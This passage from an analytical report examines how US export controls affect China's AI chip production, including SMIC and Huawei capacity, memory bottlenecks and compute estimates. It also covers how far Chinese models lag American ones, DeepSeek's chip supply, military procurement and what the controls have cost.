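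Estimates of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity come from outsiders. SemiAnalysis put N+2 at nearly 20,000 wafers a month in October 2023, and the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column on 钛媒体 from July 2026, gives a target of 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but its figures are inconsistent. It puts Huawei's 15,000 wafers a month at 43% of the total, which implies a total of about 35,000. At $10,000 a wafer, 70,000 wafers a month would bring in $2.1 billion a quarter, or two-thirds of SMIC's revenue. The 35,000 figure is more plausible, but it comes from the same unreliable column.

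SMIC's 7nm capacity falls short of demand, whatever its exact size. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. The companies competing for it include Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, and younger firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. Huawei's phones also use this capacity and could need about 18,000 wafers a month.

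### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

The processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B covers about 665 square millimeters, so a wafer has room for about 80. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. At 40%, a wafer would provide about 32 working processors, enough for 16 of the newer 910C chips, which contain two each. At that rate, 1,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 190,000 910Cs a year, if none were lost in packaging.

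That is close to the limit of 200,000 AI chips that Kessler, the head of BIS, gave for 2025. Other estimates are much higher. The Financial Times report gave Huawei's production plans, and in September 2025 Bloomberg reported Huawei's plans for the 910C. SemiAnalysis published an estimate that same month, based on supplies of processors and memory. The 钛媒体 column gives a shipment figure without explaining where it came from.

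| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | – | At most 200,000 | – |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | 400,000 planned | – |
| Bloomberg | – | About 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 planned (910C only) |
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | 805,000 | – |
| 钛媒体 | – | 812,000 | – |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. SemiAnalysis included chips containing processors Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Kessler did not explain his method, but if he counted only what Chinese factories could produce, both figures could be roughly right. The last two figures for 2025 nearly agree, but this is weak support for either, because the column may have drawn on similar estimates.

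In September 2026, Huawei said customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips linked closely enough to work like one large computer. The standard 910C version has 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would contain 384,000, though some installations may be smaller. If Huawei's claim is roughly true, the company has delivered several hundred thousand 910Cs since 2025, many of them probably with processors from TSMC.

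Huawei still can't meet demand, and it said so at the same event, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

### Memory is a separate bottleneck

More wafers from SMIC would not be enough, because an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SMIC doesn't make. The DRAM in an HBM stack stores data in tiny capacitors and needs its own factories. The manufacturer then has to thin the memory chips, run thousands of vertical connections through them and stack eight or more. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each of eight layers has a 97% chance of working, for example, only about 78% of the stacks will work.

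Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted its export to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's 910C AI chip uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. It thought that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs, but Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000.

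CXMT is good at ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its chips alongside Samsung's in the most expensive Mate 80 phones, at a density typical of the generation before Samsung's. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of 24-gigabit chips on a newer process. But making these phone memory chips doesn't show that CXMT can stack them reliably.

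In late 2025, trade publications reported that CXMT had sent customers samples of HBM3 and hoped to mass-produce it in 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing that generation in 2022. Huawei said in September 2025 that it had developed its own HBM for its next Ascend chips, but it didn't name the manufacturer, so the announcement left unclear whether China could make enough HBM.

### Chinese lithography machines

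SMIC still depends on foreign lithography machines, and Chinese companies are trying to replace them. The Shanghai toolmaker SMEE showed a model of a new "dry" machine at a trade fair in November 2026. According to Ma, SMEE claimed that leading Chinese factories were already using several units and had processed more than 10 million wafers with them in total.

A dry machine lacks the water film of an immersion machine, so it can't print lines as close together. If SMEE's machine uses 193nm light and has a numerical aperture of 0.93, about the best for this type, its smallest pitch would be about 116nm (2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 0.93). Several of N+3's upper wiring layers have pitches of 128nm or more. In principle, a dry machine could print those layers and free SMIC's immersion machines for the finer ones, but it couldn't replace the immersion machines.

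An immersion lithography machine from a Chinese company would matter more. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup. The machine was designed for 28nm production, but SMIC could use it to make 7nm chips with multi-patterning. Most of its parts came from China. Testing is still a long way from production, which would require machines that can align one layer with the next to within about 2nm, thousands of times a day.

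In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had worked on the machine, which used parts from older ones and filled almost an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main problems was making mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML.

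The prototype is an important step because EUV light is very hard to produce, but it is a poor guide to when China will have a usable machine. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 and did not get EUV machines into large-scale commercial production until 2019. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that ASML's approach works, but even if they need only half as long, a machine ready for mass production would arrive around 2034.

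### Stacking one chip on another

Huawei can also fit in more transistors by putting them in two layers, a design it calls LogicFolding. It launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in a folding phone on September 7, 2026, and claimed that the chip improved the phone's performance by 42% (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*).

The chip consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined face to face by tiny copper contacts. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes a teardown that suggests SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The upper die holds most of the logic, or calculating circuits. Much of the memory they use is directly below, so signals travel a shorter distance than they would across a flat chip. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind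 Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) questions how much logic Huawei has stacked, because the lower die is mostly memory and connections to the rest of the phone.

Shorter wires save energy. Huawei says the main processor's fastest cores use 41% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same performance. It also says it cut their voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. The energy a chip uses to switch its transistors rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would save about 33%, which makes the 41% claim plausible.

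Huawei's density claim is more misleading. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), Huawei says the equivalent density rose by about 55%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. The starting figure is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner estimated for N+3. For the new figure, Huawei appears to have counted the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. Dividing by the area of both gives 119 million, less than Huawei's figure for the older chip.

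A stacked chip also uses twice as much silicon, and Huawei is short of SMIC's wafers. The two dies are exactly the same size, about 121 square millimeters each, which fits a TechSoda report that Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them, because the US and its allies restrict the equipment for placing dies one at a time. A factory using this method can't discard bad dies before bonding. At the rumored N+2 defect rate of 0.14 per square centimeter, about 84% of the dies on each wafer would work, but only about 71% of the pairs. Bonding would add more failures.

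The stacked chip is still an improvement for phones. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, thinks it has reduced Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. Stacking would be harder for AI chips because they are several times larger and produce much more heat.

### Large clusters of weaker chips

Huawei tries to compete in AI by connecting more chips. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 910C chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell chips.

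| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit computing power | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power use | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Kilowatts per petaflop | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei's system was two-thirds more powerful than Nvidia's, but it needed more than five times as many chips and used 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. China has been adding power plants quickly, so Chinese companies may be able to afford the extra electricity. The number of chips is a bigger problem, since each 910C takes two large processors and eight stacks of HBM.

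The next generations show the same weakness. Huawei expects to have the Ascend 960DT ready in early 2027 and says it will do 2 petaflops at 8 bits, twice as much as the Ascend 950 (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). It will have 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The table compares both chips with Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025. All figures are manufacturers' specifications, and those for the 950 describe the version with the faster memory.

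| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 960DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit petaflops | 1 | 2 | about 4.5 |
| 4-bit petaflops | 2 | 4 | about 14 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 9.6 | 8 |

On paper, the 960DT will have less than half the B300's 8-bit computing power but slightly faster memory, which would make it a good chip for inference if someone can supply the HBM. But Nvidia planned to ship its next chip, Rubin, from the second half of 2026. Rubin does 35 petaflops at 4 bits in training, nearly nine times as much as the 960DT, and its memory is more than twice as fast.

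Huawei's newest supernode will combine 4,096 Ascend 960 chips for up to 8,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, according to 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*. The chips will exchange data through optical parts placed right beside the processors. Huawei says 5,500 of these parts replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). The saving, about 134 watts per chip, is useful but does not close the gap in energy use. The supernode is due to go on sale in the second half of 2027.

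Each added chip also contributes less, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Huawei says its new connections let a cluster of 100,000 chips use 35% of its computing power, up from 20%. If this holds outside Huawei's own tests, customers would get 75% more work from the same chips. That may help a company short of both wafers and memory more than a new manufacturing process would.

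Huawei also says its connections can link a million AI chips in one cluster, which is more than the highest estimate of its output for all of 2025. A million 960DTs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, would need as much HBM as about 2.2 million 910Cs contain.

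## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI and its military use?

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, partly because of the controls. Yet their best models usually trail the best American ones by only about seven months, and the Chinese military is already adopting Chinese models. People disagree about how much of that lag the controls caused and whether it justifies the controls' downsides.

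### How much computing power does each country have?

Researchers compare countries' total computing power by converting each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, usually based on how many 8-bit operations it can do per second. This works better for training than for inference, which depends more on memory speed. An H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 despite its fast memory.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing power that Chinese companies could have obtained from different sources. For legal purchases and Chinese production, it uses company reports and figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. For smuggling and renting, it uses simulations that combine many plausible values at random.

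| Channel | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. A second ChinaTalk article worked from the computing needed to train and run Chinese models and got nearly the same number. The first article's author is still confident only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude. News of the Super Micro smuggling case alone raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

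Other counts give lower shares because they leave more out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled and rented chips, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, compared with more than 70% for five large American companies. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

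These figures roughly agree. Without rented computing, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or about 9% of the world's. But ChinaTalk used some of Epoch AI's data, so neither estimate independently confirms the other.

The share of chips owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time, and the gap between the largest Chinese and American data centers is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment, company disclosures and other data that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

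### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a similar method. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question. The probability that a model answers correctly is then:

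1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, about eight months after American models first reached the same ability. According to DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were only two months old. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's tests and shows why the choice of tests matters so much.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
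| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Breaking into practice systems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the public mathematics test, so it can't separate them. Developers also can't prepare for questions they have never seen. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before it knew the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released that June was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

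News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. The gap was 2.7% in Stanford University's annual AI index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from a range of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures compare scores on different tests, and a few points near the top of the scale can represent many months of progress.

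Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows the same split. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

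A lag of seven months is plausible for a country with about a seventh of America's computing power, because AI improves so quickly that even a large shortage sets developers back by only a limited time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) cites estimates that the computing power available to developers grows 4.6-fold a year and that better methods make it three times as effective each year, for a combined gain of 13.8-fold. A developer with a seventh of the computing power and equally good methods would be about nine months behind (log 7 ÷ log 13.8 of a year).

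The same calculation implies that doubling China's computing power would shorten the lag by about three months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the largest training runs differ by as much as the national totals of computing power. Still, it suggests that chip controls are more likely to delay Chinese developers by months than by years.

### DeepSeek's chips and its shortage

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model performed about as well as American models from mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors thought that AI developers might need fewer chips. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model released a month before R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $5.6 million, and on 2,048 chips it would take about 57 days.

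The final training run was a small part of the total cost. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls on AI chips. Citing anonymous sources, SemiAnalysis estimated that the group later had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The estimate included 10,000 H100s, which the controls barred companies from selling to China. V3's design is consistent with DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s, because many of the design's improvements compensate for that chip's slower connections to other chips.

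The H800s were legal because US officials had wrongly assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that met the October 2022 limits. Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into an A800 by blowing tiny electrical fuses on it, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that they understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS didn't tighten the limits until October 2023. By then Chinese customers had bought about 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on H800s, is therefore evidence that the 2022 limits were ineffective, but it is little evidence about the stricter ones that replaced them.

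DeepSeek's efficiency gains were real, and American researchers reproduced some of them. They were roughly in line with the existing trend, in which the computing needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds each year. American developers can use the same methods on far more chips, and they generally use the computing they save to build better models. Efficiency therefore helps a developer who is short of chips, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having more of them.

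DeepSeek's staff have described the shortage of advanced chips as a serious limit. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money. In December 2025, its researchers wrote that their V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power. A developer has some reason to blame its weaknesses on a foreign government, but the second statement seems more credible because it appeared in a technical paper and concerned a specific defect.

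In July 2026 someone leaked a private talk between Liang and investors. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham's calculations support that four-to-one ratio for inference. For training the most advanced models, he puts the ratio at eight or ten to one, which would make the 16,000 chips equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's.

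DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, according to Reuters. It may have used them for the later stages, which resemble inference because the model mostly generates and scores answers. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek used them for the first stage, which requires much more computing power.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. China's lag behind the United States doesn't by itself show that they work, because European developers have been free to buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period and haven't led the frontier either. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

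The controls have also applied only in part. About two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled or rented. Some of the Huawei chips in the remaining third contain processors made by TSMC. A chip bought in 2023 is still useful in 2026, so a ban takes several years to have its full effect.

The chip shortage may have caused some of the efficiency gains that now offset it. Models use a calculation called attention to compare each piece of text with the others, which takes a lot of computing power for long documents. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese developers cut the complexity of this calculation about tenfold because they couldn't simply add chips. His explanation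 is plausible, but developers everywhere have reasons to save money, and some of DeepSeek's methods were already known inside American companies.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, makes the comparison even harder because it can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this since 2024 through bulk subscriptions to American models. The agencies said distillation had let DeepSeek understate what its models cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless."

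If the agencies are right, part of the progress credited to Chinese efficiency depended on American computing power. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate what Chinese developers could do alone from what they derive from the United States. The distinction matters for policy because tighter chip controls don't stop distillation. A Chinese developer could keep a seven-month lag by learning from each new American model, even while its own computing power fell further behind.

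The controls' effect on computing power is much easier to establish than their effect on models. Chinese developers pay several times what they used to for scarce Nvidia servers and use less efficient Chinese chips, which they would have little reason to do if they could buy freely. There are still only estimates, like the one above, of how much better their models would be without the controls.

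### Which chips does the Chinese military want?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase requests, and in some it names the chips it wants. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. Military units and academies named specific chips about 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

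Costello found a network of 374 companies connected to these purchases, including shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. Some sellers described servers as domestic although they contained American chips. He concluded that the controls had caused shortages and delays but hadn't stopped the military from getting the chips. The records are better evidence of the shortages and delays than of the military getting the chips, because a request shows only what a unit wanted. The Wire China notes that the records don't show whether restricted chips arrived.

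The Chinese military often buys AI chips in small quantities. *Silicon Twist*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found contracts for only 97 AI chips in 66,000 military purchase records published in 2020, before there were any China-wide controls on AI chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. At $38,000 each, these would cost about $600,000 and fill two servers. Smugglers get tens of thousands of chips a year past the controls, so the controls are unlikely to stop orders this small.

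Many weapons don't need advanced chips. A missile's guidance computer has to survive heat and vibration and work for decades, so designers tend to choose older chips that have proved reliable, which China can make itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further, saying that China didn't need Nvidia chips to build its military and that the PLA couldn't rely on them. But the PLA's requests for H100s show that at least some units want them, while many others require Chinese technology.

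CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick make a stronger case for the controls, based on software. The PLA is asking suppliers for systems built on commercial Chinese models, many of them trained on American-designed chips. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for command systems for groups of unmanned vehicles and a training site for cyberattacks. If the military depends on civilian developers, controls that slow companies like DeepSeek also slow the military.

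The controls can keep the PLA's models some months behind, but they can't deny it capable models. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models for anyone to download, so the PLA can use them without paying to train them. It can also use American models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Meta's Llama, which is free to download, for military intelligence work.

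The controls might matter more if the PLA moves from trials to everyday use. Sixteen chips are enough to test a model on radar data, but analyzing images from hundreds of satellites and drones around the clock would take far more. The military would then compete with civilian companies for scarce chips, although the government could give the military priority.

CSET's researchers conclude that relaxing the controls would help the PLA. They are probably right, but purchase records can't show how much it would help. The records leave out secret purchases, and nobody has published evidence that a lack of AI chips has delayed or weakened a particular weapon.

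### What have the controls cost?

The best-known study of the cost to American companies is by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three colleagues (2024). For American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls, they compared share prices after the announcement with the prices expected from the wider market's movements. The shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

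The suppliers also lost bank lending, profits and jobs, and the authors found no sign that they had replaced their Chinese customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries. Some stopped selling even to Chinese companies that the controls didn't cover. This suggests the controls cost the suppliers more than the banned sales alone. Share prices, though, reflect what investors expect at the time, and Nvidia soon recovered most of the $600 billion in market value it lost over DeepSeek.

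Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue. The US government never imposed a complete ban, and the AI boom created enormous demand elsewhere. When Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, its revenue from data center computing fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia could absorb the loss because demand for its chips exceeded supply. Toolmakers would find a similar loss harder to absorb because China accounts for a much larger share of their sales.

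The effects on Chinese companies' innovation seem to be mixed. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents from both countries to measure how far Chinese and American technology had separated in each field. In fields where the two had separated more, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and lower market values. That would fit companies working hard to reinvent things they could previously have bought. But the study covers the first two decades of the century, before the broad controls, and the relationship it found may not be causal.

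### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls argue that the next few years of AI development matter a great deal and that the controls preserve the American lead during them. They don't generally claim that the controls can stop China forever. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the share could fall to about 1% by 2028. By then Nvidia would have 11 times as much high-bandwidth memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, giving it a 99-fold advantage in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues that China's chip shortage will get worse because Chinese demand is growing faster than Chinese supply.

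Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from each other. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China in 2025, after the US restricted the H20. In 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks this is feasible and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days.

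However, Meituan's model is well below the frontier. Cunningham estimates that training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. The final training run may also be only a fifth of the computing that a new model requires. He concludes that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers build models and what they pay, and no longer determine whether they can build them. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

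The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on AI chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many of those customers it can supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes this point in reply to the critics, and also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. China was already subsidizing its chip industry by 2014, long before the controls, so they can't be the only cause of its drive for self-sufficiency. But they gave Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy Chinese machines.

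For now, the evidence better supports the view that the controls have slowed China, because the shortage of computing power is visible and self-sufficiency is still mostly a plan. The case would be stronger if the gap between US and Chinese models widened in 2027 and 2028, as old Nvidia chips wear out and the new rule limits renting. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications expert, told Global Times in November 2026 that the gap "could persist for quite some time," Tao reports. If it stays at about seven months while China's share of computing power keeps falling, the controls are delaying China less than their supporters think.

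Rising sales of Huawei chips would not settle the argument, because American bans and Chinese pressure on buyers both increase them. The critics would have much better evidence if a Chinese company trained a frontier model from the start on Chinese chips with Chinese memory, or if Chinese companies chose Huawei when they were free to buy Nvidia. To find out whether the controls themselves sped up China's progress, researchers could compare how Chinese toolmakers have advanced on machines that the United States and its allies restrict and on similar machines that factories can still import.
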